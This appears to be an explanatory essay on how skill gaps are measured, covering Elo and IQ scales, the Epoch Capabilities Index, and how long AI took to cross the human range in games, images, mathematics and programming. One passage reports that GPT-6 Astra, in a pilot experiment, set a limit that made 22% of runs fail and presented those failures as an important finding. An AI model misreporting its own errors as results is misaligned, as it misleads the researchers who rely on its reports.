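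Models are also weaker at work that a computer can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the designs useful. The newest models were still "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Choosing a good test involves judging what is worth measuring, and the reliability of each small step may matter less for that than for a long calculation.

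### Choosing the examples and counting the errors

People who argue that small differences have huge effects often cite inventing general relativity or solving a famous open problem. A forum commenter called this circular. These tasks come to mind because only the best people can do them, so they would show a huge gap however narrow the human range was. For example, only Usain Bolt has run 100 metres in under 9.6 seconds, yet in the 2016 Olympic final he was only about 1% faster than the man in fourth place.

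The writer who had used such examples accepted the criticism and suggested research in pure mathematics as a whole, instead of particular discoveries. The writer thought that some people can't do any, and that the median person's contribution would still be much closer to nothing than to that of the best mathematicians. This is a better example because the standard isn't set at the level of one exceptional person. It would be better still to choose a varied set of tasks before knowing who can do them, and then count how many each person completes.

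Another reply is that general relativity was valuable regardless of how we came to pick it as an example. If an AI system needed only slightly more ability than an ordinary physicist to make such discoveries, the consequences would be enormous. This possibility is a good reason to care about thresholds, but the discovery of general relativity doesn't show that Einstein's advantage was slight, or that many more discoveries are just beyond the ability of the best human minds.

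Another objection to the chain example is that the difference between 99% and 99.9% may not be small. Success rises by less than one percentage point, but errors fall from ten in a thousand to one. With a tenth of the errors, a chain can be ten times as long with the same chance of success, so the chain doesn't magnify the difference in error rates. On the logistic curve, going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much extra ability as going from 50% to 91%. METR's results look similar if we assume a constant failure rate. When the horizon rises from 59 minutes to a working week, reliability per minute of human task time rises from 98.8% to 99.97%, but failures also fall forty-fold, and developers needed about twenty months to achieve this.

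Neither way of counting is obviously the right measure of ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so a tenfold increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

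Defenders of the argument can reply that the size of the cause is what matters, and that a modest cause can reduce errors tenfold. Suppose a step fails whenever random noise exceeds a fixed margin, and the noise follows a bell curve. At 99% reliability the margin is 2.33 standard deviations of the noise, and at 99.9% it is 3.09. Cutting the noise by a quarter is therefore enough to raise reliability from 99% to 99.9%, which allows a chain ten times as long with the same chance of success. A difference of that size between two brains would be well within the ratios that Wechsler found for other human traits. But the bell curve and the fixed margin are assumptions, and if people fail at long tasks mainly because they lack some piece of knowledge, reducing the noise in their neurons won't supply it.

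## Why ratings cannot say how big a gap is

Elo ratings don't measure skill the way a ruler measures length. They seem to avoid the problem of choosing what to count, because they put all chess players, from beginners to world champions, on one numerical scale. But anyone could look up whether the average player is closer to a beginner or to the champion only if equal rating gaps meant equal differences in skill. The Pareto-style argument depends on a measure with that property, because calling a gain in cognition "small" assumes some scale on which it is small.

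### What a rating point means

The Elo formula starts from the ratio in which two players share the points. Suppose player A scores three points for each one that B scores against him, and B does the same to C. Elo's system assumes that A would then score nine points for each one of C's. The odds multiply along the chain, so their logarithms add. If *O* is the ratio of A's points to B's, the difference between their ratings is

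*d* = 400 × log₁₀ *O*

Turning this around gives *O* = 10^(*d*/400). A's share of the points is *O*/(1 + *O*), so A's expected score is

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A 400-point rating lead means odds of 10 to 1, or an expected score of 91%, and an 800-point lead means 100 to 1, or 99%. Elo ratings measure log-odds, so adding the same number of points anywhere on the scale multiplies the odds by the same factor. The numbers 10 and 400 are only conventions that give ratings a convenient size.

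Ratings have no natural zero, because adding 1,000 to everybody's rating changes no prediction. Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), a study of programs that play the board game Hex, set zero at the rating of an existing program that plays perfectly on boards up to nine by nine. Chess has no such reference point, because nobody knows what perfect chess looks like.

Organisers usually update a player's rating after each game. They subtract the expected score from the actual score, multiply the difference by a fixed number, and add the result to the rating. If the fixed number is 20, a player with an expected score of 76% gains 4.8 points for a win and drops 15.2 for a loss. The calculation uses only who played whom and who won.

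### A gap 1.85 or 133 times as large

In 2023 a forum writer argued that on many mental tasks the median person is much closer to a complete beginner than to the best in the world. The writer thought the gap in chess between Magnus Carlsen and the median human was 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median and a "dumb" human. A commenter replied with approximate ratings of 0 for the weakest player, 1,000 for the median and 2,850 for Carlsen. By those ratings, Carlsen is 1,850 points above the median and the median is 1,000 points above the weakest player, so the first gap is only 1.85 times the second.

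The writer replied by converting both gaps into odds. The median player should outscore the weakest by 10^(1,000/400), or about 316 to 1. Carlsen should outscore the median player by 10^(1,850/400), or about 42,000 to 1. The second ratio is about 133 times the first. The writer considered odds the true linear measure of chess ability and the rating merely its logarithm.

The commenter accepted the arithmetic but thought it measured the wrong thing. If one gap is many times as big as another, the smaller one should fit into it many times. The median player is rated 1,000 points above the weakest. A player 1,000 points above the median would be rated 2,000, and a player 1,000 points above that would be rated 3,000 and would beat Carlsen. Twice the gap between the weakest player and the median is therefore more than the gap between the median and Carlsen, which is hard to reconcile with the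 second gap being 133 times as large as the first.

The commenter also gave the example of a player who gains 50 points by solving puzzles and another 50 by studying openings. In rating points, the two together bring twice the improvement of either alone, which seems a natural way to describe it. But each step multiplies the player's odds by 1.33, and both together multiply them by 1.78, which is not twice 1.33.

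The commenter was right about diagrams like Yudkowsky's, in which readers add up adjacent distances. Odds ratios combine by multiplication, so they can't be laid end to end on a line. A writer could instead place each player at a distance proportional to their odds against the weakest player, but this wouldn't help, because it makes Carlsen look very far from ordinary people and makes all people look very close together next to a chess program. On that line the weakest player is at 1, the median at 316 and Carlsen at about 13 million, so the upper gap is 42,000 times the lower one. The program Stockfish 15, which the Top Chess Engine Championship rates at about 3,620, is at 1.1 billion. The whole human range then takes up the first 1.2% of the distance from the weakest player to Stockfish, compared with 79% on the rating scale.

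Stockfish's rating relative to human players is also uncertain. Chess programs mostly play each other and have played few serious games against people, so all their ratings could be too high or too low by the same amount.

The figure of 133 is less reliable than it looks because it depends on the extreme end of the logistic curve now used for Elo ratings. Arpad Elo, who devised the system, originally assumed that each player's performance varies from game to game along a bell curve with an SD of 200 points. Under either curve, a player with a 200-point lead should score 76%, so the two curves are hard to tell apart in ordinary games. But they give very different results when the upper gap is 1,850 points. With the bell curve, the odds for that gap are more than six million times the odds for the lower one, rather than 133 times. Carlsen would have to play average players hundreds of thousands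 of times to show which curve is right.

Comparing the expected scores directly leads to yet another answer. The median player should take 99.7% of the points against the weakest player, and Carlsen should take 99.998% against the median player. Someone who only wants to know who will win the next game could reasonably call the two gaps equal.

### Relabelling the players

All these answers come from the same three ratings, and no result on the board could show that one of them is correct. Games reveal how likely each player is to beat each other player. They don't reveal how much of anything the players have. If we replace every rating *R* by *S* = 10^(*R*/400), the expected score of A against B becomes

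*S*_A/(*S*_A + *S*_B)

For the median player against the weakest this is 316/317, or 99.7%, exactly as before. The same trick works with any function that always rises. Relabel all the players with it, and when you want to predict a game, undo the relabelling and apply Elo's formula. Every prediction stays the same, while the gaps can take almost any relative size:

| New label | Weakest | Median | Carlsen | Upper gap divided by lower |
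|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(1,000*R*) | 0 | 1,000 | 1,688 | 0.69 |
| *R* | 0 | 1,000 | 2,850 | 1.85 |
| *R*²/1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 8,123 | 7.1 |
| 10^(*R*/400) | 1 | 316 | 13.3 million | 42,000 |

Psychologists describe this with terms S. S. Stevens introduced in 1946. An *ordinal* scale gives only the order of things. On an *interval* scale, equal distances mean equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius. A *ratio* scale also has a true zero. Game results alone support an ordinal scale of skill.

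If Elo's assumption about odds is correct, his labels, unlike the others in the table, let you predict two players' score from the difference between their labels alone. The only other labels that do this are Elo's with a different zero or unit. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64%, whether they are beginners or grandmasters. Ratings are therefore an interval scale of log-odds, and the commenter's argument about fitting one gap into another is sound if the gaps are measured in log-odds. But equal steps in log-odds need not be equal steps in memory, learning speed or whatever else produces good play.

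Some rating systems don't use equal steps even in log-odds, so the same gap in points can mean different chances of winning at different levels. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) reports an analysis of European ratings in the board game Go. Weak players with a 400-point lead had a 75% chance of winning, while strong amateurs needed a lead of only 100 points for the same chance.

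Longer contests also widen the gaps between ratings. Suppose one tennis player wins 55% of the points against another. If every point were rated separately, their ratings would differ by 35. The stronger player would win about 95% of best-of-five matches, so if only matches were rated, the difference would be more than 500, even though neither player's skill had changed. Likewise, the same chess players would have ratings much further apart if organisers rated ten-game matches instead of single games.

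This makes comparisons between games especially risky. Cauwet and colleagues discuss a game's *depth*, the length of the longest ladder of players in which each beats the next at least 60% of the time, a gap of about 70 Elo points. By the estimates they collected, Go has a depth of about 40, chess 16, backgammon 4 and poker one or two. The luck of the cards hides differences in poker skill that would show over thousands of hands, so poker's low depth doesn't mean that the best players are barely better than beginners. Cauwet and colleagues also point out that a contest over who was born first is extremely deep even though it takes no skill, because the older person always wins, however small the difference in age.

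### When the gaps don't add up

Elo ratings are special only if the log-odds of winning add up along a chain of players. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) distinguish this assumption from a weaker one in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. A game is *transitive* if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. It is *additive* if the log-odds of A beating C also equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C.

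Elo ratings can put players in the wrong order even in a transitive game. Suppose A wins 55 of 100 games against B and 55 of 100 against C, while B wins 95 of 100 against C. A usually beats both of the others and B usually beats C, so the correct order is A, B, C. But B has won 140 games in total and A only 110. The best-fitting Elo ratings put B about 77 points above A and predict that B will win 61% of their games, although B actually wins 45%. B is better than A at beating a weak opponent, and a single number per player cannot represent that.

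*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) gives an example with four players, listed here from strongest to weakest. Their Elo ratings, on a different scale from the usual one, are 0.87, −0.42, 0.19 and −0.64, which puts the second and third players in the wrong order. An alternative formula gives 0.21, −0.01, −0.02 and −0.17, which puts all four in the right order. The gap between the two middle players is 40% of the whole range under Elo and 3% under the alternative.

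These examples are constructed, but real games break the assumption too. Tang, Wang and Jin tested it in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) on eight datasets, including chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble and a website where people vote between two language models' answers. For most of the datasets, they split the games at random, estimated every player's rating from one part, and checked whether those ratings improved predictions for the other part beyond what newly fitted rating differences could achieve. If Elo's model were right, the ratings from the first part could not have helped. They did help, and the researchers rejected the model on all eight datasets.

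Elo ratings are still useful. The chess data contained more than eleven million games, enough for a test to detect even trivial departures from a formula. On most of the datasets, Elo and similar systems predicted results better than more flexible systems that allow for cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The flexible systems have many more numbers to estimate, and most players have not played enough games for those estimates to be accurate.

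Ratings therefore measure short gaps more reliably than long ones. Strong players rarely play weak ones, so the estimated gap between the median player and Carlsen is a sum of many smaller gaps, whose errors can accumulate. In experiments with game-playing programs, Cauwet and colleagues measured a long gap both by adding the rating differences between each program and the next strongest, and by calculating it directly from games between the strongest and the weakest. Under Elo's assumption the two results should agree, but they did not.

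One possible reason is that even a very weak player sometimes scores a point. Cauwet and colleagues suggest borrowing a feature of some models of exam results, in which the chance of success never falls to zero. Suppose any player can take 1% of the points from any other, perhaps because the stronger player sometimes falls ill or loses the internet connection. Games between two players could then never show a rating gap of more than about 800 points, so Carlsen would seem as far from the median player as the median player does from the weakest.

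Ratings are much more reliable for ordering players than for measuring the gaps between them. Bertrand and colleagues analysed games between strong players on the chess website Lichess and found that chess was fully transitive once they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times. The computer game StarCraft II was less transitive, even among pairs who had played more than 200 games.

### IQ and school tests

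The scale of an intelligence test is just as much a matter of choice. The earliest IQs were ratios of a child's mental age to their actual age. Wechsler's tests instead compare people with others of the same age. The publisher gives the test to a large sample, ranks the raw scores, and assigns each rank the value it would have on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone ahead of 84% of people scores 115, and someone ahead of 97.7% scores 130.

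IQs follow a bell curve because test publishers arrange them that way. The standard deviation of 15 is also a convention. Other tests have used 16 or 24, and a person who scores 130 on the usual scale would score 132 or 148 on those.

A test publisher could just as easily fit the ranks to a log-normal distribution. If each SD multiplied the score by 1.5, the scores at zero, one, two and three SDs above the average would be 100, 150, 225 and about 338. The last step would be more than twice the first, whereas on the usual scale both are 15 points. Nobody's answers or rank would change. So the shape of the IQ distribution is not evidence that people are bunched together, or that the gap between an average person and a gifted one is modest. Forecasts that measure human ability in SDs have the same limitation.

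Some test makers avoid ranks and use a method close to Elo's. They estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, and the difference between the two is the log-odds of a correct answer. Each equal step in ability then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, which is more informative than a rank. Whether equal steps also mean equal amounts of understanding is still an open question.

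Rescaling test scores can change conclusions that matter for policy. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (2013), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang studied whether the gap in reading scores between black and white American children widens during the first years of school. They rescaled the scores in different ways that all kept the children in the same order. In one of two national surveys, plausible rescalings turned a widening gap into a narrowing one. In the other, they removed much of the gap's growth.

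For example, one pupil might score 40 on a reading test in the first year and 70 three years later, while another scores 50 and then 85. The gap grows from 10 points to 15. But the second pupil's score is 25% higher at the start and only 21% higher at the end, so the gap shrinks on a logarithmic scale. If the scores show only who reads better than whom, both descriptions are equally good.

Bond and Lang later replaced each test score with the average amount of education that children with that score went on to complete. After they corrected for measurement error, the gap was large but changed little during the early school years. Their scale has a clear meaning, but only in terms of education, and a researcher who used wages or reading for pleasure instead could get a different answer.

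### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI researchers have an extra reason to want a common scale. A benchmark, or standard test for AI, stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, often within one to three years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using an approach it developed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

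Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

This is the same S-shaped curve as for tasks with thresholds. *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the slope. Epoch estimates all three sets of numbers together from the models' scores, much as ratings are estimated from game results. It sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale's zero and unit.

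An index point is therefore one twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The 15% difference in their scores doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable, because Epoch could have set them at 0 and 20, or at 1,000 and 1,020, without changing any predicted score. At ten points per year, the leading models gain half the gap between these two models each year, as measured on this scale.

How much those ten points matter depends on the test. The slope is about 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Two models at 140 and 150 should score 39% and 59% on WeirdML, but 25% and 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes charts that convert it back into scores. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 mini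 with an index value of about 142 scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition for American school pupils, but 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems.

Relabelling also affects claims about the pace of AI progress. A steady gain of ten points per year makes a straight line on a graph. If we replace *C* with e^(*C*/10), the same models' capability multiplies by 2.7 every year, and the line curves sharply upwards. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the index alone whether AI capability is growing steadily or ever faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes using the scale to detect rapid accelerations, such as those that might follow if AI took over AI research. This can work for an abrupt change, because if progress suddenly doubles in speed one month, every smooth relabelling will show a doubling at that point. A gradual acceleration is much less certain, because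 another scale can turn it into a straight line.

A single number also hides differences between kinds of work. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Rankings differ more from test to test when people are included. Forum writers who tried to add human scores to the index found that most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single ranking can fit both tests, so these writers switched to four separate scales.

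High index values don't guarantee that a model can do a job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested leading models on tasks that Epoch's employees regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 met 65% of the requirements on average, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and presented these failures as an important finding about the models it tested.

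Hong and colleagues warn that although the models met 65% of the requirements, they may not be 65% of the way to automation, in either time or difficulty, because they may have met the easier requirements. A human would still have to check and repair all the work. The researchers had already removed one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

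In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newer ones that now lead the index. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This is consistent with the index, which measures performance on benchmarks, where the new models did improve. But the index doesn't show how many more points they need before they can do the work.

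A count of finished jobs is easier to interpret. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and animation, on which human judges consider an AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was first published. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Because this scale has a true zero, we can say that Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8. That does not mean Fable 5 is twice as capable, since many of the projects may be similarly difficult.

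### Computation, knights and hours

A measure other than game results might settle how big the chess gaps are. For machines, an obvious candidate is the computation needed to get from one level to the next. In Jones's Hex experiments, each tenfold increase in training computation raised a program's rating by about 500 points until it came close to perfect play. That is about 150 points per doubling, enough to win about 70% of games against a version trained with half as much.

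Doubling the computation adds a different number of rating points in other games. According to one forum commenter's rough history of computer chess, hardware has improved by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade since the 1960s, while the best programs gained about 400 points per decade. This comes to between 40 and 60 points per doubling, but the gain from computation alone is smaller because programmers also improved the software.

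The rate also varies within one game. Cauwet and colleagues varied how many simulated games a program ran before each move in Chinese Dark Chess, a game with hidden pieces. On the normal board, going from 300 simulations to 1,000 added about 79 rating points per doubling, while going from 5,000 to 25,000 added only 16. On a board twice the size, the figures were 58 and 30. A gap near the top of the rating scale therefore took more computation to close than an equal gap lower down, and how much more depended on the size of the board.

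Even if every doubling of computation added 50 points, the dispute between the two forum users would remain. The median player would be 20 doublings above the weakest player, and Carlsen would be 37 doublings above the median, a gap 1.85 times as large. But 20 doublings multiply total computation by about a million and 37 multiply it by about 137 billion, so measured this way the upper gap is more than 100,000 times the lower one. Doublings are the better unit for someone waiting for hardware that improves at a steady pace, while total computation is better for someone who has to pay for it today.

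Chess players have an older way to measure a gap in skill, in which the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has also helped develop chess programs, estimated how large a rating lead makes up for a missing knight. Rated about 2400, he broke even without a knight against students rated about 1800, so the knight was worth 600 points. He thought a missing knight would also even the game between players rated 1800 and 1400, 1400 and 1100, or 1100 and 900. He estimated that a knight was worth about 1,000 points against an opponent rated around 2400, but perhaps 50 among average eight-year-olds, who often lose pieces by accident anyway.

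Measuring the gaps in knights reverses the conclusion of the forum dispute. By Kaufman's figures, climbing from 1,000 to 2,850 takes about four steps, each large enough for the stronger player to start without a knight and still have an even game. Below 900, a knight is worth somewhere between 50 and 200 points, so climbing from 0 to 1,000 takes at least five steps and perhaps as many as eighteen. By this measure, the median player is further from the weakest player than from Carlsen. These figures are one expert's impressions, but the general pattern is plausible because an extra piece is worth little to someone who will soon lose it.

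How much material a program can give a grandmaster also depends on whether it has been trained to exploit human mistakes, which its rating against other programs does not measure. In 2016, the program Komodo narrowly beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, in four games with small handicaps such as a missing pawn. In 2020, the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 when it played without a knight. Ordinary programs choose moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply well, so they do little to set traps from a losing position. Since 2020, developers have trained versions of the program Leela Chess Zero specially for handicap games, and these have beaten grandmasters at fast chess while playing without a knight.

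Hours of training are an even worse unit for measuring a gap. Among the Argentine masters in Gobet and Campitelli's study, the slowest needed almost eight times as many hours as the fastest to reach the same level. Most people would not reach Carlsen's level after any number of hours, so for them the upper gap cannot be measured in hours.

Average error per move agrees better with the ratings, at least between 2200 and 2700, where equal steps in rating went with equal reductions in error. But both are measures of play, so their agreement doesn't show how different the players' minds are, and measuring the gap in knights, computation or hours gives different results.

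### What survives relabelling

Ratings are still good evidence of which player is better and how a game between them is likely to go. Stockfish is better at chess than Carlsen on every scale in this section. A player with a 100-point lead will probably score close to 64% if both players have played enough rated games against similar opponents.

The order of the ratings is also enough to date when machines overtake people. A chess program passes the median player when it scores more than half the points against median players, and it passes the world champion when it scores more than half against him. Squaring the ratings or turning them into odds changes neither date. The time between the dates has a true zero and can be measured without assuming how much skill a rating point represents. But it depends on how much money, hardware and effort developers put in, so a gap that took decades to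 cross in one game may take months in another.

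## How long AI takes to cross the human range

The Pareto-style argument implies that AI may pass quickly from ordinary to extraordinary ability. We can check this forecast against several tasks in which machines have already crossed all or part of the human range. They took from about 18 months to nearly half a century.

### Broken watches

AI Impacts argues that differences between people are weak evidence of how hard it is to make a human-level mind smarter, and supports this with a comparison to machines in general. For example, removing a random part from a working watch will probably make it run badly or stop. The broken watch is still almost identical to a good one, but that doesn't mean watches are easy to design, and adding a random part to a good watch won't improve it.

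Grace's rocket cars and her point about harmful mutations both support the objection that noticeable variation between people may be only weak evidence that better minds are easy to design. Suppose we start out thinking that better minds are equally likely to be easy or hard to design, and that such variation has, say, a 95% chance of appearing if they are easy and an 80% chance if they are hard. Seeing it should then raise our probability for "easy" only from 50% to 54%.

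Grace allows that the variation would be more informative if the harm done by a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human. AI Impacts also describes discoveries that would support stronger conclusions. If human intelligence were rising rapidly because of new brain structures, such structures would probably not be very hard to find. If people became much smarter by spending more energy on thinking, scaling up a machine would probably bring large gains too.

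The objection removes one reason to expect a fast crossing without supplying any reason to expect a slow one.

### Alexander's attempts to reconcile the evidence

In his 2017 post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander tried to reconcile Yudkowsky's drawing with the slow progress of chess programs. He found the mutation account incomplete because it explains why people differ, but not why their differences should be large compared with the gap between people and mice.

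He thought chess might make poor use of the brain. He imagined a girl whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a block-building game. She needs a calculator, so she builds one from the game's blocks, and it does a couple of operations per second however fast the computer is. A brain that evolved for swinging through trees may have to play chess in a similarly roundabout way. Bad players would then play almost as badly as possible, and good players would be those who had found a way to use more of the brain's power.

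On this account, machines should cross the human range slowly in chess and quickly in tasks the brain evolved to do, such as recognising objects. Alexander's counterexample was driving, which depends on sight and movement. In 2017 he had the impression that driverless cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

He also considered whether machines might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that only their average was in the human range. Driverless cars, for example, had faster reflexes than people but coped badly with ice or animals on the road. He was still surprised that the average so often fell within the human range. A commenter's good answer was that people only hold contests between humans and machines when both sides have a chance, so nobody organises one in compiling spreadsheets. This selection also biases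 any list of crossing times towards slow cases, because few people record the crossing in tasks such as arithmetic, where machines overtook everyone almost at once.

Alexander's remaining explanation was that the human range really is enormous. He compared people to whales, which differ from one another in size by more than an elephant differs from a bacterium. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees have 275 to 500. He judged the spread among the men to be about equal to the gap between the smallest of their brains and a chimpanzee's. The spread is somewhat smaller, at 450 cubic centimetres compared with a gap of at least 550. He also argued that most harmful mutations make a brain less efficient without shrinking it. If so, volume understates how much people differ.

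A measure that adjusts brain size for body size gives mice 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger as a ratio (five times versus three), but the gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger as a difference (five units versus two). Alexander didn't know whether to compare ratios or differences. The two forum users who disagreed about Carlsen's rating had the same difficulty. Using dates to measure how long AI takes to cross the human range is one way to avoid it.

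### Six crossings in games and images

AI Impacts first estimated that chess programs took about 40 years to climb from a rating of 1300 to 2800, that draughts programs took about 40 years to go from amateur to world-class play, and that Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. Its researchers later worked out start and end dates more carefully and added other tasks:

| Task | Start | End | Time |
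|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program rated about 800 | 2006: a program rated above any human | 49 years |
| Draughts | 1956: a program that beats novices | 1994: a program that draws with the champion | 38 years |
| Go | Before 1987: programs better than beginners | 2017: a program beats the top-ranked player | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998: programs can beat new players | 2018: a program beats a strong professional | About 20 years |
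| Detecting diabetic eye disease | 1996: slightly worse than specialists | 2016: level with specialists | 20 years |
| Classifying photographs | 2012: better than an untrained person | 2015: better than a trained person | 3 years |

The chess dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), which takes a beginner's rating as 800. The end point is the program Rybka 1.2, whose rating of 2902 on a Swedish list of chess computers was higher than any human's before or since. Ending in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, would give 40 years. AI Impacts rejected that date because winning one match does not prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. The starting rating is less certain because it comes from a graph whose sources the researchers could not find.

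Chess programs gained about 43 rating points per year while crossing the human range. From 2006 to 2020 the top rating rose to 3558, a gain of about 47 points per year. Rating points are an imperfect measure of progress, but these figures give no sign that progress sped up as programs approached or passed the best human players.

The program rated 800 in 1957 was probably also the first complete chess program, so machines seem to have gone from not playing chess to playing it like a human beginner in almost no time. From Yudkowsky's drawing, we would instead expect a long climb to the bottom of the human range and a short one through it. Machines must have reached the human range so quickly partly because a human beginner at chess is close to the worst player possible.

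AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* starts with a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM, which appeared on television in 1956. It ends in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before illness forced him to withdraw. The end date therefore marks rough equality with the best player rather than a clear win.

How long AI took to cross the human range in Go depends heavily on where the range starts. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) measures from programs that were better than human beginners to 2017, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. That took more than 30 years. Alexander had earlier used Go as an example of very fast progress. The step from professional to champion level took about six months. In September 2015 no program had ever beaten a professional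 in an even game, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

Korzekwa (2020) had less evidence for StarCraft, a computer game in which players build and command armies. The starting date of the crossing comes from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. It is also based on the original game, while the end date is based on DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the sequel. AlphaStar beat a professional who had finished around 13th in that season's championship, so it had not yet passed the best human. How well it compares with people also depends on whether the rules let it give commands faster than a human can.

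The medical case covers only a small part of the human range. A test for diabetic eye disease has a *sensitivity*, the share of diseased eyes it catches, and a *specificity*, the share of healthy eyes it clears. Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, gives specialists an average sensitivity of 82% and specificity of 95%. The first program, in 1996, had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 84%, so it caught more disease than the specialists but raised about three times as many false alarms. Google's program of 2016 had 97.5% and 93.4%. Johnson says this took "around ten years", but the dates are 20 years apart. Programs took those 20 years to go from slightly below the specialists to about level with them.

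Image classification is the only task in the table that resembles Yudkowsky's drawing. In the ImageNet contest, programs name what is in a photograph and get five guesses. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried it without training and had a median error rate of 19%. A researcher who had practised on hundreds of pictures got 5.1% wrong. The best program's error rate was 28% in 2010, 15.3% in 2012 and 4.5% in 2015. Researchers had worked on image classification for more than 14 years before a program matched an untrained person, but by 2015 the best program had passed the practised researcher. This also fits Alexander's idea that the human range is narrow in tasks for which the brain evolved.

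Six tasks are a small sample, and four of them are games. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes an independent attempt to measure more crossings. Its author switched to studying the strengths and weaknesses of programs, partly because researchers test some programs only against experts. Without results against ordinary people, no one can date the start of a crossing.

These crossings also mix training with underlying differences. A commenter on Grace (2015), *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, compared a chess champion to a language model given extra training on one subject, such as British history. The extra training might improve the model's answers as much as 20 years of general AI progress would, but nobody would conclude that the underlying models varied widely in intelligence. Similarly, the 49 years in chess are the time AI took to get from the level of an untrained person to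 that of a highly gifted and highly trained one. The photograph contest compares people before and after practice, so it hardly measures talent. To test the Pareto-style argument, we would want to know how long AI took to get from the level of an average person with ten years of chess training to Carlsen's.

### Mathematics, programming and science since 2021

Language models have crossed parts of the human range much faster. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the best models of 2019 as barely coherent and those of early 2023 as able to answer questions fluently.

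In 2021, researchers published MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and tested a few people on it. A computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics solved about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved about 90%. The best language models at the time solved about 7%. Google's Minerva reached 50% in June 2022, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 95% on a 500-problem sample in September 2024. Language models took a little over two years to go from around the student's level to the gold medallist's.

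The Olympiad itself is harder. In July 2024, two DeepMind systems together scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. They took up to three days on some problems, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, OpenAI and DeepMind each had a system that scored 35 within the time limit, enough for gold, although several teenagers got full marks. During 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. AI took about four years to get from the level of the reluctant student to solving these problems, and less than a year and a half to get there from Olympiad gold.

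Competitive programmers write short programs to solve puzzles against the clock. In February 2022, DeepMind reported that its AlphaCode ranked near the middle of the field in contests on the website Codeforces. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university contest, where the best human team solved 11. AI therefore took about three years and seven months to go from the level of the median contestant, who is already far better at programming than most people, to outscoring the best team. Two months before the finals, a human programmer beat OpenAI's entry in a ten-hour contest in Japan with more open-ended problems.

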